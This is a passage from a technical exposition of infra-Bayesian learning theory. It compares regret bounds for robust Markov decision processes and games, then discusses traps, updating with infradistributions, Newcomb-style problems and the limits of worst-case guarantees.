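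Infra-regret avoids both results because it sets a weaker standard. The opponent with the lock could change the code in every episode, so a hypothesis that allows all of its moves has a promised value barely above the low reward. But the designer could add a sharper hypothesis for each code, under which that code always earns the high reward. Each of these hypotheses has a high promised value, and the agent again needs about 2^H episodes to find out which one holds.

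### Regret against the value of the game

Tian and colleagues chose a weaker benchmark too, the value of the game, which is the most that the agent can secure against every possible opponent. Their algorithm runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm at each step and state. Each one treats the immediate reward plus an optimistic estimate of the next state's value as its own reward. The algorithm never estimates transition probabilities, which the agent couldn't learn without seeing the opponent's moves. Once T is at least H³SA, regret is at most of order

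H² S^(1/3) A^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithms. The number of moves available to the opponent doesn't appear, which matters when there are several opponents and their possible joint moves multiply.

The power 2/3 comes from estimates that lag behind the opponent. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, restated here with rewards. Suppose a second-step state pays 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and nothing in the last 10,000. The average reward there is still 0.99 after the last episode, so over those 10,000 episodes the first-step learner overestimates the state by a total of almost 10,000. If the agent remembers only the last W episodes, adapting to a change adds about W to its regret, but it has to keep relearning from fewer observations, which adds about T/√W. The two terms balance when W is about T^(2/3),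 so the regret is also about T^(2/3). Liu and colleagues proved that a more recent algorithm of this type, from *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), can have regret of this order, so a better analysis of the same algorithm could not improve the power.

### The bound for robust Markov decision processes

Appel and Kosoy reached the power 1/2 with E2D, their algorithm for turning forecasts into actions. Their class contains every *1-bounded* robust Markov decision process with given H, S and A. A hypothesis is 1-bounded if at least one environment satisfying it keeps the expected reward for the rest of the episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does and whichever state it is in. The promised value is then at most 1 per episode, though other environments satisfying the hypothesis may give a reward of up to 1 at every step.

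This class is too large for their estimator, because no finite list of numbers can describe every possible credal set. They therefore replace each hypothesis with a simpler one, a *partial halfspace* hypothesis. For each step and state, it picks one recommended action and leaves all the others open. For the recommended action it imposes a single inequality,

E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c,

where f gives each next state a number between 0 and 1, and c is a constant. (A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary.)

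The natural choice is to recommend M's best action, take f from the values at the next step, and set c to the value of the current state. At the depot, the simpler hypothesis recommends the side road. It requires the expected total of the reward on the road, plus 0.9 for arriving early or 0.4 for arriving late, to be at least 0.70. The chance of arriving early no longer has to be 0.6, and can be 0.5 if the robot earns an average of at least 0.05 on the way.

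Every environment that satisfies M also satisfies the simpler hypothesis, and the two hypotheses have the same promised value. Low infra-regret on the simpler hypothesis therefore implies low infra-regret on M. With H = 5 and S = 10, the simpler hypothesis needs only 550 numbers and 50 recommended actions.

Inequalities were hard to learn in the bandit problems with many directions. They cause less trouble here because each one concerns a single action in a single state, and there are only HSA such combinations, or 200 in this example. The decision-estimation coefficient, suitably modified, is of order √(HSA) × ε. The estimator's inaccuracy is of order HS², up to logarithms, so ε is about √(HS²/T). Multiplying the coefficient by T gives infra-regret of order

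H√(S³AT).

### When the new bound is better

The total reward in Tian and colleagues' game can reach H per episode, so we divide their bound by H to put it on the same scale as this one. The newer bound is then smaller when S^(3/2) A^(1/2) T^(1/2) is less than S^(1/3) A^(1/3) T^(2/3), or equivalently when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is more than 40 million episodes.

Liu and colleagues have since proved a third bound, also with the power 1/2. They count states over all steps together, so their S is HS in the notation used here. The table gives all three bounds on the same scale for H = 5, S = 10 and A = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

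| Result | Growth of regret | Per episode, T = 1 million | Per episode, T = 1 billion | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | H(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 0.17 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | H√(S³AT) | 0.32 | 0.010 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | H^(3/2) S√(AT) | 0.22 | 0.007 | No |

The benchmarks also differ. Appel and Kosoy's environment responds to the action the agent has just taken, while in a Markov game both players move at once. With Ellsberg's second urn, tossing a coin raised the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.5 only if the chance of red could not depend on the bet. If the opponent keeps changing the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6, Appel and Kosoy's bound may guarantee only 0.4, however many episodes there are, while Tian and colleagues' guarantee approaches 0.5. Liu and colleagues make this point in explaining why the earlier √T bound doesn't settle their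 problem.

Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is higher against an opponent that plays the same way in every episode. Their class includes complete hypotheses, and one of these describes such an opponent exactly, so the agent has to learn the best reply. If the opponent plays badly, the best reply could earn much more than the value of the game.

The benchmark in Liu and colleagues' bound, the *empirical Nash value*, has both advantages. It is the value of the game when, in each state, the opponent can use only the ways of playing that it used in some episode. In infra-Bayesian terms, this is roughly the promised value of the sharpest satisfied hypothesis, with simultaneous moves. Appel and Kosoy's general framework allows such hypotheses, since a credal set can depend on how the agent randomizes, but their episodic bound doesn't cover them.

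Neither √T result comes with a practical algorithm. Liu and colleagues' agent tracks every table of predicted values on a fine grid. In the example above, with a million episodes, the number of tables has more than 200 digits. An efficient algorithm with √T regret exists for agents that can see the opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural here, because the "opponent" is the part of the world that the hypothesis leaves open. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm exists without that assumption.

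### One unbroken life

These bounds count episodes, so they are no use to an agent whose whole life is one episode. Such an agent needs a different way to measure success in the long run. The usual choice is discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward is

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ r_t, summed over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where r_t is the reward in round t. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry 63 percent of the weight, and when γ is 0.9999, they carry 1 percent. As γ approaches 1, any fixed period of exploration becomes almost free.

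A class of environments is learnable in this sense if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero on every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. Gelb's sequence gives the infra-Bayesian version. Because an action can now affect everything that follows, a hypothesis M gives each policy a credal set of entire infinite histories. Let L_γ(π, M) be the lowest expected discounted reward of policy π over that set. The infra-regret of π on M is

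max over π′ of L_γ(π′, M) − L_γ(π, M),

and a class of partial hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies makes this tend to zero for every M in the class.

The speed can differ between hypotheses. For ordinary environments, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this to show that a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. The agent can prepare for only the first few hypotheses when γ is low and add more as γ approaches 1.

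The post also names a broad learnable class, which consists of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. According to the post, a class is learnable if no brief mistake does too much harm under any of its hypotheses. When the agent can always get back to where it was, it loses only the time it takes to undo a mistake, and that loss becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

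### Traps

If a mistake can be permanent, learning may be impossible. Suppose the first action is a or b. In environment θ₁, a leads to a reward of 1 in every round, and b leads to a reward of 0 in every round. In θ₂, the rewards are swapped. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy starts with a. The agent earns p in θ₁ and 1 − p in θ₂, while an agent that knew the environment would earn 1 in both. Its regrets are 1 − p and p. They add up to 1 for every γ, so they can't both tend to zero, and the class is not learnable.

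The agent finds out which environment it is in after one round, but by then it can no longer use the information. If the same choice came at the start of each episode, the agent would waste at most one episode.

Partial hypotheses do not change this result, because θ₁ and θ₂ are already partial hypotheses whose credal sets have one member each. They can, however, describe a cautious option. If the agent has a third first action, c, which leads to a reward of 0.6 in every round in both environments, the pair is still not learnable, since the two regrets add up to at least 0.8. But a single hypothesis M can require c to give a reward of 0.6 in every round without specifying the results of a and b. Both environments satisfy M, which guarantees a value of 0.6, and an agent that plays c has no infra-regret on M.

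The class containing only M is therefore learnable, and its agent is safe, but the agent never gets the reward of 1. The designer also has to leave θ₁ and θ₂ out of the class, because playing c has a regret of 0.4 on each. So a weak hypothesis keeps the agent out of the trap only because the designer has decided in advance not to require the larger reward.

### What an agent can do about traps

*Performance guarantees* describes traps as a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, and one that infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to answer. The real world is full of traps, most obviously death.

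One response is to minimize B, the prior-weighted average regret, instead of requiring low regret under every hypothesis. This always gives the agent a policy to follow. Suppose θ₁, θ₂ and M have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Playing c is then worth 0.6 on average and playing a or b only 0.1, so the agent plays c. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, playing a is worth 0.7, so the agent plays a and earns nothing for the rest of its life if the environment is θ₂. B is then 0.22 for every γ, so the bound B/ζ on regret under θ₂ is 2.2, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. The choice is optimal by the agent's own weights, but this approach doesn't protect an agent whose weights are bad.

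Another response is to assume that there are no traps. With partial hypotheses, this assumption has to be stronger than usual, because the agent needs a way back in every environment that satisfies the hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis allows the action "go back" to succeed with any probability from 0 to 1. The action then always fails in some environments that satisfy the hypothesis, so a state that looks escapable is a trap in the worst case.

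Recent research on robust Markov decision processes with long-run average reward makes assumptions of this kind. According to *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common assumption is ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. If this holds for one central set of transition probabilities, it also holds for every other set close enough to it. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only *weak communication*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. But the agent learns from a simulator of the central probabilities, where it can sample any action in any state as often as it likes, so a trap does no harm during learning. *Robust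 Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also takes the worst case over a given set around one central model, and studies how many samples a nearly optimal policy requires.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) comes closer to describing an agent that learns during its only life. The environment has one fixed set of transition probabilities, which belongs to a known collection. The probabilities in different states can be linked, as when a patient's genes affect many stages of a disease. Wang and Si show that any policy whose average regret tends to zero uniformly over the collection also has the best possible worst-case average reward. This is because no policy can do better in the long run under a given set of probabilities than the best policy for that set, and a policy with vanishing average regret matches that best policy under every set.

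Such a policy exists under weak communication. Without further conditions it may not exist, and Wang and Si construct a case where every policy has regret proportional to T.

They also point out that a policy can have a good long-run average despite heavy early losses. If a policy never stops exploring, its total reward falls increasingly short of T times the worst-case average, typically by an amount of order √T. They therefore designed a policy that starts by following the best policy for the worst model in the collection. It tests whether the observations fit that model and switches to ordinary learning if they don't. Its expected total reward never falls more than a constant below T times the worst-case average.

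This environment is much more constrained than one that merely satisfies a partial hypothesis, because its probabilities can't change once they are set. The true environment is therefore always one of the complete models in the collection, so the problem is realizable. None of these average-reward results bounds infra-regret for an agent that has to learn, in a single run without resets, which partial hypotheses its environment satisfies.

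The agent could also get advice from outside. In the example with θ₁ and θ₂, one correct answer to the question "Is a safe?" removes all the regret. An advisor who is right 90 percent of the time reduces the regret to 0.1 in both environments. The agent can reduce it further only if it can wait and collect several independent opinions before it acts. The advisor can help without knowing the best policy. If it reliably identifies the actions that do permanent damage, the agent can avoid those and learn everything else by trial and error. The guarantee then depends on the advisor being reliable, which the agent can't safely test by ignoring a warning.

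## Updating beliefs and choosing whole plans

An agent can choose its whole policy before an episode starts, or it can revise its beliefs after each observation and then decide what to do next. For a Bayesian agent in an ordinary environment, both methods lead to the same actions. This agreement is called dynamic consistency, and a maximin agent with a credal set may not have it.

### A plan that conditioning reverses

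An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg's 1961 article used a similar urn. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1 whatever it does. If it isn't, the agent hears "not yellow" and bets on red or black, winning 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise.

Let q be the chance of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of yellow is then 2/3 − q. An agent that plans to bet on black gets 1 if the ball is black or yellow, which has a chance of 2/3 whatever q is. An agent that plans to bet on red gets 1 if the ball is red or yellow, which has a chance of 1 − q and could be as low as 1/3. An agent that follows the maximin rule therefore plans to bet on black.

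Now the agent hears "not yellow" and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its credal set. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red, even though it had planned to bet on black after this announcement. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have paid up to 1/3 in advance for someone to hold it to black.

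The bet on black was safe in advance because yellow also paid, and any shortage of black balls meant more yellow ones. Conditioning drops the yellow branch and the protection that came with it. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this problem is general, because the best maximin plan often hedges between branches, and an agent that updates each distribution separately forgets the branches it was hedging against.

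Economists have proposed several ways to update a set of distributions. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) compares two of them. Full Bayesian updating conditions every member, as above. Maximum likelihood updating first discards all members except those that gave the observation the highest probability, then conditions the rest. Kovach's own rule keeps every member that made the observation likely enough, with a threshold that depends on the observation. The other two rules are special cases of it.

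With this urn, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distribution with no yellow balls. Red then has a chance of 1/3 and black 2/3, so the agent sticks to its plan to bet on black. But if yellow pays 0 instead of 1, the best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, while betting on black guarantees 0. After maximum likelihood updating, the agent still prefers black, so it abandons the plan.

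| Lower expectation | Red, if yellow pays 1 | Black, if yellow pays 1 | Red, if yellow pays 0 | Black, if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Full Bayesian updating | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood updating | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A threshold between these extremes doesn't help. Both versions of the game have the same credal set and the same announcement, so a rule that uses only those must rank the two bets the same way in both, but the best plans require different rankings. An update rule that always preserves the best plan must therefore also depend on what yellow would have paid.

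### Beliefs with a weight and a constant

Infradistributions store this extra information. An infradistribution is built from pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over outcomes, the weight λ is at least 0, and so is the constant b. The value of a reward function f under such a pair is

λ E_μ[f] + b.

The weight records how probable μ made the observations so far, and the constant records expected reward from branches that those observations have ruled out. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of these pairs, and the lower expectation of f is its smallest value over the set. By convention, a reward that is always 0 must have a lower expectation of 0, and a reward that is always 1 must have a lower expectation of 1. A credal set is the simplest case, in which every pair has λ = 1 and b = 0. (The full definition adds some technical conditions.)

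When the agent makes an observation, it changes each pair in two ways:

- It keeps the weighted probability λμ(x) of every outcome x that the observation allows, and sets the others to 0.
- It adds to b the sum of λμ(x)g(x) over the excluded outcomes, where g(x) is the reward that its plan would have earned under x.

The agent then subtracts the same amount from every constant and multiplies all the pairs by the same factor to restore the convention about rewards of 0 and 1. Neither operation changes which option is best.

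Aryal and colleagues note that the first two changes turn straight lines into straight lines and so create no new corners. Their agent therefore only has to store the corners of the set. The urn's set has two corners, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. If yellow pays 1, they look like this after the announcement:

| Corner | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
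|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as in the original plan, so the agent still bets on black. If yellow pays 0, both constants are 0 and the lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, which again matches the plan.

The rule works in general because a plan's value under any pair is the reward from branches that are still possible plus the reward from branches that are not. The update moves the second part into the constant without changing the total, so every way of continuing the plan keeps the same value under each pair and the same minimum over all pairs.

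The constant depends on the rewards in the excluded branches and on what the agent would have done there. For example, suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and has to say "heads" or "tails," without randomizing. In one environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads." The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and the coin lands heads.

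If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, the constants are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better worst case. If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25. The worst case is then 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails," so it should say "heads."

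Bayes' rule is the special case in which the set contains a single distribution. Let P be the probability of the observation and c the expected reward from the excluded branches. After the update, the value of f is P × E[f | observation] + c. The final step subtracts c and divides by P, which leaves the ordinary conditional expectation, E[f | observation]. Since c is the same for every option, it can't affect the choice. It matters only when members of the set have different values of c. To check their code, Aryal and colleagues gave a Bayesian agent and a single-distribution infra-Bayesian agent the same hypotheses, and the two behaved identically.

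Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, expressed in terms of preferences between actions. Kosoy prefers another description, which drops the pairs and treats a belief as a function that assigns an expected value to each possible reward function. The value of an average of two reward functions equals the average of their values under a probability distribution, but can be higher under an infradistribution. For example, the bets on red and black in Ellsberg's second urn are worth 40 dollars each, but half of each together is worth 50.

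### Should a belief depend on rewards?

This rule makes an agent's beliefs depend on rewards in branches that did not happen. That seems wrong if a belief is an opinion about the world, since the prize for a yellow ball is not evidence about the color of a ball that isn't yellow.

When the agent is unsure between hypotheses, the payoff on yellow also affects how much weight each one gets after the update. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the urn above and to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each color. The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference between two lower expectations, one for getting 1 on every remaining branch and one for getting 0. For the known urn this is 2/3, the ordinary probability of "not yellow." For the unknown urn it is 1 if yellow pays 1, and 1/3 if yellow pays 0. Hearing "not yellow" therefore raises the weight of the unknown urn from 0.5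 to 0.6 if yellow pays 1, but lowers it to about 0.33 if yellow pays 0.

These numbers make more sense as measures of how much the agent's choices matter under each hypothesis. If nothing the agent does from now on can affect its guaranteed reward under a hypothesis, the difference is 0 and that hypothesis has no effect on the decision.

The agent also doesn't have to hold such beliefs. As Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, it can keep its original credal set, choose a complete policy at the start and follow it. The update is a way to work out the rest of that policy as the agent goes. The infra-Bayesian guarantees are about total expected reward from the start. By that standard, the agent should stick to its policy, because switching to red reduces the guaranteed reward in the urn game from 2/3 to 1/3.

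A critic can reply that the yellow branch is no longer possible, so the agent should now care only about the worst case that remains. The urn example shows that the two standards conflict, but not which one the agent should follow. Sticking to the plan is also less attractive if the agent has found a mistake in the reasoning behind it. In practice, the rule also means that two agents with the same evidence but different goals can't simply share their updated beliefs, and that an agent whose goals change has to go back to its original credal set and update again.

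### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a rational agent should assign every claim a single probability instead of a range. His example has two bets on a claim H, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for sure.

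Suppose an agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The lower expectation is −$5 for bet A, at probability 0.8, and −$7.50 for bet B, at probability 0.1. If the agent applies the maximin rule to each bet separately, it refuses both and misses the sure $5 it would get by accepting both. An agent with a single probability always accepts at least one bet, because A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 0.6, and B does if it is above 0.4.

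The argument works against an agent that judges each bet in isolation. If the agent instead knows that both bets are coming and applies the maximin rule to whole policies, it compares the worst-case result of each policy. This is $5 for accepting both bets, $0 for refusing both, −$5 for accepting only A, and −$7.50 for accepting only B. The agent therefore accepts both. It has no reason to change its mind after accepting A, because adding B raises its worst-case result from −$5 to $5.

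The agent's earlier choice about bet A affects what it stands to win or lose by taking bet B. This answers the objection that the agent now treats B differently depending on what it did earlier, since it would refuse B if it had turned down A. B insures an agent that already has A, so that it gets $5 for sure, but B is just a risky bet for an agent that turned A down.

This answer depends on the agent knowing about bet B in advance. Suppose the agent thinks B will be offered with probability s, whether or not H is true. The policy of accepting A, and then B if it is offered, guarantees an expected 5s − 5(1 − s) dollars, which is positive only if s is above one half. The agent refuses A if it thinks B is less likely than that to be offered, or if it has no idea how likely the offer is. It then also refuses B if B is offered. Elga's argument therefore keeps some force when the second bet is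 a surprise, although such an agent never knowingly turns down a sure gain.

### Environments that react to the policy

Planning matters even more if something in the environment can predict the agent's policy. In the thought experiment counterfactual mugging, Omega, the near-perfect predictor from Bob's bets, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that conditions on heads considers only the $100 loss, so it refuses. Even a Bayesian agent with a single distribution abandons the best policy here, because its payoff on tails depends on what it would do on heads.

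Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, is the best-known case of this kind. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one. A predictor has already filled the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one, and left it empty otherwise. In the version that Aryal and colleagues ran, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing:

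| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Taking both boxes earns $1 more whatever the predictor did, and causal decision theory recommends it because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But if the predictor is right with probability α, a policy of taking one box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. One-boxing therefore earns more when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, it earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. Randomizing can't beat the better of these two policies, because expected reward is linear in the probability of one-boxing.

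In the simulations, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below. Choosing between whole policies therefore gives the right answer here, but this is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Once the policy is fixed, all the probabilities are known, so there is no set of distributions to take a minimum over. Any agent that compared whole policies by ordinary expected reward would have made the same choices.

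Learning is harder for an agent that estimates the value of each action separately. If the agent almost always takes one box, an accurate predictor of its policy almost always fills the closed box. When the agent occasionally experiments by taking both, it usually earns $11. Two-boxing therefore looks better, so the agent does it more often, and the predictor stops filling the box. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that such agents can fail to converge to the best policy in these environments.

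### Infinite reward for wrong predictions

In the usual definition, an environment responds to the actions an agent takes, not to what the agent would have done in other situations. The original infra-Bayesian theory represents a predictor in these terms by combining a partial hypothesis with an artificial reward. The hypothesis lets the predictor make any prediction, and it gives the agent infinite reward if the agent ever acts differently from the prediction.

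Under the maximin rule, the agent picks the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. Without the infinite reward for a wrong prediction, one-boxing guarantees $0 and two-boxing guarantees $1, so the agent takes both boxes. With the reward, the worst case for each option is a correct prediction. One-boxing then guarantees $10 and two-boxing still guarantees $1, so the agent takes one box. The predictor is never wrong, so the agent never receives the infinite reward and never observes anything that contradicts the hypothesis.

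Kosoy told AXRP that she first introduced this device as an ad hoc trick and later found a more natural version, in which a hypothesis can assign an empty credal set to an impossible outcome. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent plans as though the prediction cannot be wrong.

The device works only with deterministic policies. If an agent could take one box with probability 1/2, any definite prediction would be wrong half the time, so the expected reward would be infinite. A finite bonus fits learning theory better, but it may be too small to rule out a wrong prediction that is unlikely to be tested or will be tested only in the distant future.

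It also fails if a prediction is never tested. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The predictor may wrongly expect the agent to take both and so leave the second box empty. The agent then never sees it full and can't prove the prediction wrong. Under the hypothesis, the second box may be empty whatever the agent's policy is, so the agent has no reason to plan to take only that box.

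Kosoy describes the condition for success as a kind of fairness: the environment must not punish the agent for what it would do in situations that have no chance of happening. Adding noise can meet this condition. If the second box is sometimes full regardless of the prediction, the agent has a chance to disprove a wrong prediction, and the device works again. Kosoy thought this worked but was "a little hacky," though learning agents often need some random exploration anyway.

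### What the regret bounds use

The regret bounds in earlier sections need only credal sets, without weights or constants, whether they come from Kosoy's thesis, Appel and Kosoy's general theory, or Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 work. The bounds don't depend on the new update rule or infinite rewards either.

The algorithms learn only by revising how much to rely on each hypothesis, and the credal sets inside each hypothesis stay the same. The agent chooses once per round, even when a round is a whole episode, so it can't change its plan partway through. The urn game becomes a round with two actions, "bet on red if the ball isn't yellow" and "bet on black if the ball isn't yellow." Their lower expectations are 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent chooses black.

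Robust Markov decision processes avoid the problem in another way. The environment can choose from the credal set at each state independently of its other choices, so working backward through the steps gives a consistent plan without any constants. The urn lacks this independence, because more black balls mean fewer yellow ones. A designer could ignore this link and let the chance of yellow range from 0 to 2/3 and, separately, the chance of red after "not yellow" range from 1/3 to 1. The agent would then be consistent, preferring red both before and after the announcement, but its guarantee would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, because the hypothesis would no longer fix the combined share of black and yellow balls at two thirds.

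Appel and Kosoy's framework can also handle a repeated Newcomb's problem without infinite rewards. If each game is one round and the agent's action is its policy for that game, a hypothesis can assign a reward of 10 to one-boxing and 1 to two-boxing, before rescaling to between 0 and 1. This works even though the predictor fills the box before the agent moves, as long as the outcome depends on the chosen policy as the hypothesis describes. The agent can then learn to take one box by trying both policies. The same approach works for counterfactual mugging and transparent boxes. However, the designer has to divide the agent's life into separate games.

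The update rule would be most useful to an agent that lives one long life and can't choose its whole policy in advance, but the regret bounds don't cover that case. Kosoy has since said that she is not sure the update rule was necessary, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

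## What the guarantee costs and when it says little

An agent with low infra-regret earns, in the long run, at least the promised value of every hypothesis in H that the environment satisfies. But if the environment satisfies only the hypothesis that allows everything, and no action guarantees a reward, the promised value is 0. Any behavior then meets the guarantee, even choosing actions at random. The guarantee is useful only if the environment satisfies a hypothesis in H with a worthwhile promised value.

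### Good luck and the hot stove

The guarantee may not rule out an obvious mistake. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns it. The agent avoids the stove while everything else goes badly. But if the rain stops and it finds a coin, and together these are worth more to it than avoiding a burn, it can touch the stove and still earn the amount guaranteed under its hypothesis.

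Suppose the agent earns 0.2 on each day it avoids the stove, and between 0 and 0.8 from everything else. A hypothesis that describes only the stove guarantees 0.2 per day. If everything else brings an expected 0.5 per day, the agent can touch the stove every day and still earn more than the guaranteed 0.2. A more detailed hypothesis might add that everything else brings at least 0.4. The guaranteed value is then 0.6, and the agent can touch the stove on at most half of all days in the long run. With a minimum of 0.48, the limit is a tenth of all days. The limit approaches zero only as the minimum approaches the expected 0.5.

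In the discussion below *Performance guarantees*, a commenter replied that the agent touches the stove to explore. The commenter compared it to early chemists, who may also have looked foolish but whose experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. David Matolcsi, who wrote the post, answered that his agent had already burned itself many times, and that it was odd for good weather to remove the guarantee that it would stop. The commenter agreed that the regret bound allows the agent to keep touching the stove, but pointed out that a natural algorithm such as UCB would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

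One stronger requirement the commenter considered to exclude the mistake was that the agent's policy should remain optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. For example, suppose observation p gives a reward of 0.9 and observation q gives none, while action a adds 0.1 and action b adds nothing. Under the hypothesis that allows everything, the worst case is that p never appears, so a policy that plays b right after seeing p, and a otherwise, is optimal. With noise, p sometimes appears, and only always playing a is optimal.

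But an environment can satisfy several hypotheses that have different optimal policies, so the requirement must allow any policy that is optimal, with noise, under some sharper version of a satisfied hypothesis. In one such version, playing b after p makes another p more likely, which makes the foolish policy optimal again. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it may have to keep touching the stove occasionally.

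### Hypotheses about averages

A designer might try to capture good luck with hypotheses of the form "the stove burns, and everything else brings at least m per day on average." It is hard to choose the period for the average. An average over every 100 days is a proper hypothesis, but the environment may alternate between good and bad stretches that keep getting longer. Some 100-day periods are then entirely bad, no matter how good the average is over a whole life.

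An average over the agent's whole life would cover this case, but the hypothesis would then depend on how long the agent lives. The definition of learnability keeps each hypothesis fixed as the agent's lifetime grows. *Performance guarantees* shows what can go wrong without this rule. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by getting burned for half its life, however long it lives. If the number of burns grew only as the square root of the agent's lifetime, the test would take 100 days out of 10,000 and 1,000 out of 1,000,000, so the fraction of the agent's life spent on the test would shrink toward zero.

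### Why expect good hypotheses?

Diffractor and Vanessa set out to solve the problem of misspecified priors. Partial hypotheses reduce this problem, but a class of them can still be misspecified if the environment violates every informative hypothesis in it.

An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some properties of the world to be simple and easy to compute, even if the world as a whole is not. People rely on such properties all the time, for example when they expect a hot stove to burn them even though they can't predict the weather. This makes it plausible that satisfied hypotheses exist, but it doesn't show that they guarantee much reward, because a regularity can be perfectly reliable and still leave open most of what the agent cares about.

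The commenter on *Performance guarantees* also argued that a prior can probably be both rich and tractable. A version of Solomonoff's prior that limits how long each program may run would be rich enough. It is intractable only because some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. The commenter considered this obstacle fragile and thought a variation on the prior might avoid it. The commenter also cited deep learning, where simple algorithms do well in many domains. An agent might also represent hypotheses symbolically and reason about them without running them, as people seem to do.

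Deep learning is good evidence that computationally efficient methods can find useful regularities. But training a network doesn't produce a list of partial hypotheses, or a proof that the network's infra-regret on them is low. Matolcsi doubted that anyone would find a meaningful description of a hypothesis class that is both detailed enough to give good guarantees and realistic for an agent smaller than its world.

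### What a larger class costs

Adding hypotheses about outcomes the agent sees anyway need not slow learning much, because the inaccuracy bound for Appel and Kosoy's estimator grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. A designer can therefore include many hypotheses that each set a different minimum for the agent's luck.

Hypotheses about actions the agent would otherwise avoid can take far longer to test. Suppose the designer adds the hypothesis that the stove burns the agent 100 times and then gives it the maximum reward forever. To learn whether this is true, the agent has to touch the stove 100 times, which takes 1 percent of a life of 10,000 days. If the designer also adds a similar hypothesis with 5,000 burns, the agent must either risk half its life on a test or risk missing a large reward. Leaving such hypotheses out saves this time, but then the agent has no guarantee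 of finding the reward if one of them is true.

### How pessimistic is the agent?

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, so it doesn't have to plan around every absurd possibility. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, for example, but nobody should plan the day around that. If strokes are rare under one of its hypotheses, the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly.

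The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of hypotheses. Suppose a meteor may hit the earth tomorrow. Working today is worth 1 if the meteor misses and 0 if it hits, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.1 either way. If a single hypothesis allows both a hit and a miss, the guaranteed value is 0 for working and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so the agent says goodbye. If a hit and a miss are separate hypotheses with weights of 0.01 and 0.99, working has an expected value of 0.99, so the agent works.

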